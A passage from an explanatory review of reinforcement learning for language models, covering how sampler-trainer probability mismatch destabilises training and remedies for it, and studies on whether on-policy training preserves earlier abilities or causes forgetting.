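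*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with VeXact and once with the standard sampler vLLM. They used each batch of responses for only one update, so every response came from the current weights.

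Reward on held-out maths problems rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067 with vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact, so the difference in software alone was enough to make training fail.

Clipping often cannot detect this mismatch because many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program before forming the ratio. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.20 with the same weights, the true ratio is 2 but the recomputed ratio is 1. In a GRPO test with a smaller model, the reward eventually fell close to zero when training used recomputed ratios, but stayed at about 0.93 in the VeXact run.

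Using the sampler's own probabilities gives the correct ratio, but the reward still fell to about 0.4, probably because the training program calculates an improvement for its own version of the policy, which may not improve the sampler's version. In a separate check of early training, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

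Correcting the mismatch exactly can also cause trouble. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio between the two programs' probabilities as

k = p + (1 − p)D,

where p is the training program's probability for the token and D is the factor by which the two programs' odds differ. If D is 3, k is only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 but 2.8 for one with p = 0.1. A few large disagreements on uncertain tokens can therefore dominate an update.

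Two remedies worked well in these studies. Yu and colleagues cap large disagreements, with a tighter limit on k for confident tokens. Their method had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. In the VeXact study, capping the ratios while also rejecting responses with too much total mismatch gave results close to those without mismatch.

The severity of the problem varies. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) struggled to find natural settings where the mismatch was severe enough to reveal differences between the best correction methods within a few hours of computing. They were comparing corrections with each other, so their difficulty is compatible with the VeXact result. Short tests can also miss late failures, such as the decline of the 30-billion-parameter model, which began only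 after step 280.

Mismatch matters more when the model acts in an environment. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) finds that, with the same interval between weight refreshes, Marek and Ryabinin's method kept learning stable on maths tasks but failed in the game Crafter. In a game, a different action changes the situations that follow. Crafter's rules did not change, so the shift was still policy-induced.

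### Does on-policy training preserve old abilities?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own current responses, with supervised training on fixed answers. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation, then tested the models on other tasks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities.

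Their explanation is that on-policy training changes the model less. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and correct answer C 10% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% B and 25% C. Among all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original, about 0.92. Supervised examples that all use C would push the model towards 100% C, with a divergence of 2.30.

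The divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. (This predictor measures divergence from the original model to the new one, while the example and the supporting theorem use the opposite direction. In the small task, both directions predicted forgetting well.)

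Two further tests support the explanation. On the chemistry task, on-policy training kept its advantage even when the model learned only from correct responses, so the benefit did not depend on learning from mistakes. On the image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test online methods that learn from old data, such as those in the robot studies above.

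In apparent contrast, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that on-policy training can erode abilities even when the set of prompts never changes. In GRPO, a prompt gives no learning signal if all its responses are correct or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. As the model changes, the prompts it learns from and the responses it writes to them change too.

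To isolate the effect of these changes, Shen and colleagues saved the above-average responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured *unrecovered loss*, which is each prompt's best success rate so far minus its current one, averaged over prompts. The original order caused more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model on coding, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

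The order of the data therefore matters, but this was supervised training on another model's responses. The reinforcement learning runs are more direct evidence. On maths, an 8-billion-parameter model ended an average of 17.5 points below its earlier best results. Mixing some of its own past successes into its training reduced this loss to 4.5 points and raised its final success rate from 34.4% to 41.3%.

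The clearest failure was on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard training stalled at a 31.8% success rate, while training with past successes reached 58.6%. Once the model stopped solving a puzzle, it got no signal for relearning how. The robots with a state coverage gap had a similar problem, because they got no new data from states they had stopped reaching.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues compare on-policy training with supervised training and test abilities outside the new task. Shen and colleagues compare a model with its earlier best on the kind of problem it is still practising. A model trained on-policy can forget less than one trained with supervision and still forget a good deal. For example, a Llama model trained on coding gained 36.7 points overall, but would have gained 45.8 without the losses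 it never recovered.

The studies differ on what to preserve. Shenfeld and colleagues recommend staying close to the original model, but this cannot protect abilities that the model acquires later. When Shen and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, it limited learning as well as forgetting, and on maths it left more unrecovered loss than replaying past successes did. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the best remedy for forgetting in much larger models remains uncertain.
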